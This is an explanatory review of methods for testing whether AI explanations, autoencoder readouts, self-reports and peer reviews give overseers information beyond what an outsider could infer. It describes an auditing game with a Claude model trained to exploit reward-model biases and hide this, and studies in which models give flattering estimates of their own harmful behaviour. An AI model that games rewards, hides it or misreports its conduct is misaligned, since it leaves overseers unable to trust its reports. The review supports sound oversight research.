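The best evidence that autoencoders give overseers new information comes from an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

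Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a shortcut baseline by running the same auditing agent on the same task with and without the autoencoder's explanations. Agents that had the autoencoder but couldn't search the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, such agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

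Li and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the autoencoder began as a copy of the misbehaving model. Its descriptions may have drawn on its own memory of the invented documents as well as on the activations. This matters less for an auditor than it would in a scientific test, since the copy's memory came from the model under investigation. The grading may also have favoured agents that had evidence from inside the model, because the researchers revised an earlier grading guide to give credit for such evidence. They thought the old guide undervalued it, and they checked the new one against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

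The autoencoder's benefit also depended on what else the auditor had. When the agents' search covered only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

One case from real use is harder to attribute to the prompt. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before anything in the conversation clearly indicated this. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Nobody reports asking a model to explain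 the behaviour from the conversations alone, so a model given only those might have had the same idea.

### Where the baseline misleads

The result depends on how capable the model standing in for the overseer is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every prompt wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. By that comparison, the descriptions add a lot. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the document alone, so the descriptions can add far less for an overseer as capable as Opus.

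Both results can be right, because usable information depends on the reader. If the engineer simulates herself with a model that knows far more about caches than she does, she may dismiss a review that would have taught her something. If the model knows less than she does, she will credit the review with things she already knew. She could run one weaker and one stronger model and see whether the verdict changes.

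Two systems can get equal scores without reaching their answers in the same way. If the reviewer and the model without the code each diagnose 30 of the 50 faults correctly, but only 18 of those faults are the same, the reviewer has diagnosed 12 that the other model missed. The comparison from *Conditional probing* avoids this problem because the engineer gives the model without the code a copy of each review and checks whether that model's diagnoses improve. Later sections apply versions of this comparison to introspection and to reviews of papers whose abstracts the overseer has read.

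A failed baseline doesn't prove that the task has no shortcut. Feng and colleagues made this point in 2019 about question-only and hypothesis-only baselines. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever the question and the passage share an unusual word. A model that sees only the question or only the passage can't exploit this, so both baselines fail. A model that sees both can score perfectly by matching words, without understanding either. Similarly, the reviewer might beat a model that can't see the code just by blaming whichever component both the ticket and the code mention most often. The engineer could add a baseline that applies this rule to see how well it scores.

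A poor test can also make the tool look less useful than it is. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. On another task, with yes or no answers, an oracle seemed to be guessing because it nearly always answered "no". But when Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer, it ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time.

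Finally, if the baseline can solve nearly every item, the comparison can't show what a tool adds. Bauer and colleagues try to avoid this when they write training questions for oracles. They have a language model cut a chain of thought in two and ask about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations at that point might contain the answer if the model has already worked out what comes next. The engineer faces the same problem if her old tickets describe the symptoms so well that any programmer could name the cause. To find out whether the reviewer uses the code, she needs faults whose tickets point to the wrong component.

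## Comparing a model's self-report with an equally informed outsider

Suppose the reviewer blames the cache, and when the engineer asks why, it answers that a setting in the configuration file keeps prices for 24 hours. The setting is there and the explanation is sensible, but she already has the file and the diagnosis, and another model given both could have written the same answer. She is now asking what made the reviewer blame the cache and what diagnosis it would give if the code were different. For that question, an explanation that an outsider could have guessed from the transcript is an echo, even if everything in it is true.

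An overseer can test whether an AI code reviewer's explanation helps someone predict how the reviewer will respond to altered code. She can also test whether the reviewer predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same facts can predict it.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an observer can predict a model's answer to a changed version of a question after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. If the 24-hour setting really led the reviewer to blame the cache, deleting the setting should change the diagnosis. Leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct for explanations that give away the answer. Counterfactual simulatability avoids that problem because the observer already knows the original answer and learns nothing from an explanation that restates it.

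Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score. An observer, itself a language model, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the tested model will answer the changed one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

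NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70 of the reviewer's 100 answers without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations removed 10 of 30 errors, so NSG is 33%. A negative score means the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most questions asked for a yes/no decision about a short record, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The changed question usually came from a real record that differed in at most two details. Explanations improved the five observers' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%.

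Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Part of the gain may have little to do with what an explanation reveals about the model. Without explanations, the observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 12% to 20%, but any confident argument for the original answer might have had the same effect.

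Mayne and colleagues tested how much an outsider could supply by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Averaged within each of five families, these borrowed explanations had an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. An outsider could therefore have supplied roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, and only the remaining tenth might reflect self-knowledge. Some of that tenth may come from reasoning that the models wrote before answering, which the outsiders had not seen, but the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, also had a small advantage.

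### Unusual behaviour and human readers

Explanations did much worse in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), whose tests of activation readers came up in the previous section. AI agents searched replies to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

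The researchers asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain behaviour of this kind. Five observers, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The observers predicted no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone.

The researchers then trained the two models on the agents' findings to name causes and cite the edits that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strongest observers could already predict well from the transcript, so believing the explanations was more likely to make their predictions worse.

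Human readers may gain confidence from an explanation without predicting much better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 could be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because the explanation always came second, some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the question again.

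AI judges appeared to benefit far more than the volunteers did. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. But the volunteers had to guess every time, while the AI judges could decline. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so declined guesses probably counted as errors. If so, part of the gain came from judges becoming more willing to guess.

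### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model explains | What the observer has without the explanation | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Decisions about short records | The question and the model's choice | NSG of 11% to 37% |
| Karvonen and colleagues, untrained models | Unexpected behaviour in open-ended replies | The full transcript | None |
| Hong and Roth, human readers | Yes/no answers to factual questions | The question and the answer | 2 points more accuracy, much more confidence |

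Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the positive one because the tasks differ. A decision about a patient depends on a few listed details, and an explanation that names the important ones applies directly to the next patient. A mistake in an open-ended reply may depend on a parameter name that nobody would think to mention. Results also varied by task in Mayne and colleagues' study, where average NSG was 43% on diabetes records but 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations scored −30%.

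The observers' baselines also differed. A full transcript often shows how the model approached a problem, so an explanation can add less than it could for an observer who has seen only "yes" or "no".

AI observers can also ignore an explanation and do the task themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) had observers predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, observers given only a task description and the category names scored above 70%, so they shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations changed their predictions little.

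The usual remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that observers can't rely on what they already know. But when the names were replaced, the explanations that scored best merely revealed which category each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation for comparison, testing more of the cases that the model gets wrong, and using several observers.

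The three studies of self-explanations differ in task, baseline and observer, so their results don't show which of these differences matters most. The open-ended study is probably the closest match to the engineer's situation, because she has the whole transcript and wants to understand surprising behaviour in code.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, the direct access to one's own states that an observer lacks. An explanation based on such access could contain privileged information about the model.

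Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about hypothetical answers, such as what the second character of their reply would be if they had to complete a given sentence. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested both on datasets that neither had trained on.

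Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

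The ability was narrow. Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they couldn't beat that guess on questions about long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user pushed back, which matters more to an overseer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

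### Replies with closer outsiders

A model may predict itself better than an outsider does only because the outsider is a very different model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included very similar models, such as versions of one model that started training from different random weights. They used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each of 21 open-weight models, they measured D, the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, and M, the preference it expressed when asked which was better English.

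If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should track its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-twin. Once the researchers allowed for how similar two models' probabilities were, they found that a model's stated preferences agreed no better with its own probabilities than with the other model's. The result was the same on a simpler task, choosing the next word. However, the stated preferences tracked any model's probabilities only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25 in the grammar experiment. The models also had not been trained to predict themselves, so the study doesn't rule out an ability that such training would bring out.

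*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a claim that models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The four models tested nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models that read the prompt and the sentence guessed the setting about as well as the model that wrote the sentence, and neither did better than chance. This is a hard test because temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities, so the text may be the only trace of it that the model can see.

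The temperature study also proposes a stricter definition. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any report a third party could produce with the same computation or less. Otherwise the overseer could just as well ask the third party.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison from *Looking Inward* on their own, more varied data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect each of the two models, with 23,944 examples per case. For each target model, the outsider predicted as well as the insider. An earlier study of the same two models found that the insider had an advantage, but only for planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that such advantages may be fragile or that varied tasks may need more training data before an advantage appears.

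In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied behaviour closer to an overseer's concerns, such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to pushback. Twelve models estimated how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
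|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Models also showed no special insight when given their own records. Their predictions then had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28.

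*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that models can have privileged access on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

### A probe that reads only the input

The outsider can be a simple classifier instead of a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used a linear probe like the one Denamganaï trained on activations, but gave it only the input.

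Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that sorts sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations. The model sees some sentences with their labels and has to label new ones. Because the labels come from activations, success looked like evidence that the model could inspect its own internal state. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the numbers that represent the input's words before the first layer processes them. The probe matched or beat the model, so the sentences alone were enough to predict the labels. In another version, they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common label.

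An experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic avoids this shortcut. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked them whether they noticed anything. The prompt didn't indicate whether he had done so, but the models sometimes detected the change.

Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude, but two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, gave similar results. The researchers then added trials where they left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Both models often reported altered activations in these trials too. Even when allowed to name the prompt as the cause, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Their reports may therefore mean only that something is unusual. An overseer could still learn something from such reports, but she would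 be wrong to treat them as descriptions of what had happened inside the model.

### Where the comparison breaks

The result depends on the choice of outsider. A model nearly identical to the reviewer will predict the reviewer well, so the reviewer may show no advantage even if its report comes from its internal state. A very different model may predict the reviewer poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection.

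It also depends on how much there is to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 4% on a test of ability, because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. A model could hardly beat an outsider there. On tests of whether agents break their instructions, the share reached about 97%, so a failure to beat outsiders means more. On the two tests of this kind, models predicted themselves slightly better than they did when asked about a generic agent, but other models' descriptions of themselves worked about as well.

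A model can also pass the test by simulating itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then answer "u". Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded this way, which would explain why they failed on long replies. An outsider can't do this, so the model appears to have self-knowledge, but the overseer could learn as much by running the model on the sentence, using about the same compute. The engineer would also learn only what the reviewer would say about altered code, but she wanted to know why it would say that.

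Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to describe. Blandfort and Pawar found that their trained models partly described how they had behaved before the training, but the evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on answers from a Claude model without giving it any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time.

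The measured gain is smaller with a stronger observer, even though the explanations stay the same. These are the results for each observer in Mayne and colleagues' study, averaged over the tested models. The last two observers judged a smaller sample.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
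| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest observers still have clearly lower normalized gains, even though normalizing is meant to allow for a high starting point. With explanations, the three weaker observers did about as well as the two strongest did without them. Much of what the weaker observers learned from the explanations may therefore be what a more capable reader could work out alone.

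## Scoring a review by what it adds to the abstract

The tests so far have scored outputs against something the overseer could check, such as the true cause of an old fault or a model's answer to a changed question. An editor who receives a review of a new paper has no correct review to compare it with. But she has usually read the abstract, and a review can sound expert while adding little to it.

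*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes two reviews of one paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The human reviewer leaned towards rejection because the problem had a known solution, and cited a textbook exercise. GPT-4, which had received the whole paper, praised its theoretical contribution, called its narrow focus both a strength and a weakness, and recommended more experiments. Much of GPT-4's review would fit hundreds of other papers.

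### Paying a review for predicting another one

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way to score reports when there is no correct answer to check them against. Their method, peer prediction, rewards a reviewer whose report makes a second reviewer's independent report easier to predict. The second report can be wrong, as long as it depends on the paper in such a way that two people who have read the paper carefully tend to notice some of the same things.

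Suppose each reviewer judges a paper either sound or flawed. Past records show that when one reviewer finds a paper flawed, the other does too 70% of the time. When one finds it sound, the other finds it flawed only 20% of the time. The editor uses the first report to predict the second, then pays the first reviewer the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the second reviewer actually said. A reviewer who privately thinks the paper is flawed can expect −0.88 bits if she says so and −1.72 bits if she calls it sound. (The editor can add a fixed amount to make the payments positive.)

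Honesty is a reviewer's best strategy here only if the other reviewer is also honest. If both always write "sound", each scores −0.32 bits, which is higher than the average score for honest reviewers.

The method also requires an estimate of how likely one report is given another. An editor can estimate this from past records for ratings, but not for written reviews, because hardly any two are the same. Lu and colleagues get the probabilities from a language model, which can estimate how likely any text is to follow another. Their first version, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), gives the model one review and scores that review by the log-probability the model assigns to a second review.

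### When both reviewers use the same shortcut

A review that only repeats the abstract also helps predict the second review, because the second reviewer has read the abstract too. If the abstract describes a new learning algorithm, both reviews will probably mention training.

A paper might claim in its abstract that its method trains models twice as fast. Only the experiments section shows that the authors compared it with a rival method they had not tuned properly. One review only praises the speed, while another reports the unfair comparison and doesn't mention speed.

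Suppose the second reviewer praises the speed. The predicted chance of that is 20% with no information about the paper, and 80% given either the abstract or the first review. The chance that the second reviewer also reports the unfair comparison is normally 5%, but 40% if the first review reported it. If we treat the two points as independent, we score each review by how much it raises the log-probability of the second review.

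| What the predictor already has | Review being scored | Second reviewer reports the flaw | Second reviewer misses the flaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeats the abstract | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Nothing | Finds the flaw | 3 bits | −0.66 bits | 0.8 bits |
| The abstract | Repeats the abstract | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The abstract | Finds the flaw | 3 bits | −0.66 bits | 0.8 bits |

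The averages assume that the second reviewer notices the flaw 40% of the time. When the predictor doesn't have the abstract, the empty review scores 2 bits and the useful one scores 0.8. Once the predictor has the abstract, the empty review scores zero because it only repeats the abstract, while the useful review still scores 0.8 bits.

Lu and colleagues' second version, the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM), therefore also gives the language model the abstract. They prove that a thorough and honest reviewer should outscore one who relied on the shortcut if thorough reviews share information that neither the abstract nor the shortcut supplies. The proof assumes that the language model's probabilities are close to the true ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. In their experiments on ICLR 2020 papers, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's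 and then GPT-3.5's. Including the abstract lowered the AI reviews' scores more than the human reviews' scores.

### How GEM-S computes the score

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this payment rule into a measure of how much a review adds. They call the basic measure GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, and the version that takes account of a synopsis GEM-S. If x is the review being scored, y the second review and z the abstract, then

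GEM-S = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | z)

First, GPT-4o rewrites both reviews as lists of short judgements, each beginning with one of four phrases, such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes". This removes style, so that two reviews don't look related just because their authors write alike.

A smaller model, Llama-3.1 8B, then receives the abstract, the first list, and an instruction to act as the second reviewer. The program feeds it the real second list one token at a time, rather than having it write one, and records the probability the model assigned to each token. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives log P(y | x, z). The program repeats this with "Not Available" in place of the first list to get log P(y | z), then subtracts that from the first value. GEM does the same without the abstract.

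The average GEM-S score over many papers estimates the conditional mutual information between the two reviews given the abstract. In the earlier examples, Y was the true answer to the overseer's question. Here Y is a second reviewer's opinion, and most of the method's weaknesses come from that substitution.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues first compared the scores with human ratings. Students in a graduate course had written about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and the instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.48 for GEM-S, 0.43 for GEM and 0.30 for GEM without the rewriting step. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when asked to grade the reviews directly.

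The examiner did worse when the researchers altered reviews. They took 300 papers from ICLR 2023, changed one human review of each, and measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations. The first three changes below remove information, so they should lower the score, and the last three add none, so they shouldn't raise it.

| Change to the review | AI examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
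| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Pad with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The third row matters most for detecting echoes. The AI examiner rated reviews by a model given only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had read the paper. GEM-S correctly ranked the human reviews higher, and taking the abstract into account made the gap three times as large as it was with GEM.

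The difference is still modest for judging a single review. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random real review would outscore a random abstract-only review about 66% of the time. An editor could use GEM-S to compare two reviewing systems over hundreds of papers, but she would make many mistakes using it to reject individual reviews.

Resistance to padding also depends on which model does the rewriting. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.2 90B for that step, padding raised GEM-S scores by 0.11 standard deviations and rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised them by 0.16. The correlation between GEM and the instructor's grades fell to 0.27.

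### The ICLR 2023 benchmark

The researchers then had 20 language models review the 300 papers and scored the results against human reviews. They used three baselines: nothing, the abstract, and the abstract plus a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated by each paper's authors. Claude 3 Opus scored highest on all three, with 25.8, 11.5 and 5.9. GPT-4o scored 20.1, 7.6 and 2.8.

These scores come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Some may also have been trained on the human reviews, because ICLR had already published them. Xu and colleagues propose repeating the benchmark on each year's new papers to avoid this.

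Several large models outscored the average human reviewer when the baseline was empty or contained only the abstract, but human reviewers scored highest once it also included the authors' own claims. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models were good at finding and repeating the contributions and limitations the authors had stated, while human reviewers often left them out. An editor who had read only the abstract could have learned something from those points, but one who had also read the authors' claims would already have known them.

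### Later tests and uses

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested whether such scores can identify individual bad reviews. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 30 reviews of each of 100 ICLR papers. Some instructions asked for an accurate review, while others asked for distortion or minimal effort. Two accurate reviews of a paper should predict each other better than an accurate one and a bad one do. With GPPM, this held in 41.7% of comparisons, worse than guessing. With a measure similar to GEM, it held in 48.4%. On summaries and translations, the figure for GPPM was 64% to 74%.

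Good-faith reviews still had a clearly higher average GPPM score than the bad ones, so the scores contained some information when averaged over many reviews. The study didn't test GEM-S, which conditions on the abstract and might have done better.

Robertson and Koyejo's own method uses a language model to judge whether two reviews concern the same paper, and needs no token probabilities. It did well on summaries but reached only 54.4% on ICLR reviews. It also gave real human reviews an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.89 for AI reviews written with minimal effort. Nearly all the other reviews in the pool came from GPT-4o-mini, so a human review that raised different points probably had less in common with them.

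Other researchers have adapted the approach. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models. One model predicts another's answer with the help of a third model's answer, and the score is again a difference between two log-probabilities. *PromptNCE* (2026) prompts a model to state the probabilities, because many commercial systems don't reveal the token probabilities that GEM needs. But GEM doesn't seem to have become a standard tool. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI peer review, doesn't include GEM among the evaluation methods it discusses.

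### Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward

Peer prediction can also score short answers. In Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers score higher when they are more common than the group predicted.

Lu and colleagues mention a question that shows why this can help, which is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city. Suppose 65% say yes, but everyone had predicted that 75% would. "No" is then surprisingly common, at 35% instead of 25%, and scores ln(35/25) = 0.34, while "yes" scores ln(65/75) = −0.14. The correct answer gets the higher score, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

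Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a paper from August 2026, use this score to train a model. The prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion about it. The model responds 64 times, each time giving an answer and a prediction, and these responses serve as the group. A response that gives answer k earns

score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

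Here x̄ is the share of the group that gave each answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions, and y is the response's own prediction. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, without using the correct answers.

The theory assumes that honest and sycophantic answers are separate. Each response either reports what the model believes or, with probability λ, repeats the user's opinion regardless of that belief. If w is the distribution of honest answers and eᵥ puts all its weight on the user's opinion v, the answers follow

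ŵ = (1 − λ)w + λeᵥ

Under this and some further assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer receives a lower reward on average than an honest one when the group is large and predicts well. They don't prove that training will reduce λ. If the group predicts badly, the user's opinion can be surprisingly common and receive a reward.

To support the assumption, they point to responses in which the model reasons toward one answer and then gives the other in the final line. But a user's opinion can also influence the reasoning. Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggested that models treat such opinions partly as evidence. A model that comes to believe the user's claim would count as honest here when it repeats it.

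The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, and 100 test questions. Before training, 23% of the model's answers changed when the prompt included the user's opinion. After training, 4% did, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same way but rewarding correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 5%. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers reduced it to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute, so the new method is useful mainly when nobody knows the correct answers.

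The result didn't carry over reliably to other models. Of the five that Mytsyk and colleagues trained, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 showed a significant fall in flip rate on these questions. For Phi-3, this happened only with the prompt format used in training. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose which saved version of Phi-3 to test, because the automatic rule had picked one that gave the same answer whatever the user said. They ran each experiment only once.

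It is also unclear why the training works. When the researchers rewarded only accurate predictions, SmolLM3's flip rate still fell to about 9%, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. They suggest that the prompt, which describes a reward for surprisingly common answers, may have had an effect. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers, training collapsed towards a single answer, and the flip rate in the ordinary test rose to about 47%.

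### Where the approach breaks

Peer prediction gives little or no reward to a reviewer who finds something everyone else missed, which is the kind of reviewer an overseer most needs. In the worked example, the review that reported the unfair comparison scored −0.66 bits when the second reviewer overlooked that flaw. Adding reviewers helps only if one of them also notices it.

A high score can also be misleading, because reviewers may agree for reasons unrelated to the paper. If two reviewers repeated a fashionable opinion that the editor already held, GEM-S would count it as added information because it isn't in the abstract. Xu and colleagues warn that if every review came from GPT-4o, their method might give GPT-4o the highest score. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at leading AI conferences, so an editor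 can't assume that the second review is independent human work. Bayesian Truth Serum has the same problem when all the responses come from one model. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their reward would preserve any mistake the model believes.

Reviewers could also exploit the score. Robertson and Koyejo point out that someone could fill a review with details from the paper, useful or not, to increase its overlap with other reviews. GEM's rewriting step should limit this because it leaves out details about the paper's content. But after that step, a reviewer who identifies the untuned rival method and one who vaguely complains about the experiments may end up with nearly the same line.

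Whether a review scores above zero depends on the scoring model. Gemini Pro's reviews added 9.5 beyond the abstract and the authors' own claims with Llama-3.1 8B as the scorer, but −0.3 with the 70-billion-parameter version. The choice of scorer matters less for comparing systems, since the two rankings of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.90, but an editor checking whether a review adds anything would get opposite answers.

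One possible reason is that a list of judgements about any paper helps a small model predict what another list will look like. Xu and colleagues' test on restaurant reviews somewhat supports this. When they replaced each review with one of a different restaurant, the average GEM-S score fell by only 0.28 standard deviations. The editor could check for this by scoring reviews of unrelated papers and subtracting the result, much as Denamganaï did for explanations with a shuffled-evidence floor.

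The abstract is only part of what an editor knows. She may also have read the introduction, handled an earlier version of the paper or worked in the field for years. She can add documents to z, as the benchmark did with the authors' claims, but she can't easily write down her expertise. The engineer could apply the method to code reviews by using her ticket as z and asking a colleague to review the same code independently. If the ticket leaves out her suspicion about the cache, but she has mentioned it to her colleague, a review that repeats it will still score well.

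## Checking reviews against the author's own text and planted errors

Many papers include a section on their own limitations. A review that lists the same limitations can look critical, but an editor who has read the section learns little from the review. GEM-S would count those points in the review's favor unless the editor added the section to the baseline. She can check for repeated points more directly by comparing the review with the section point by point.

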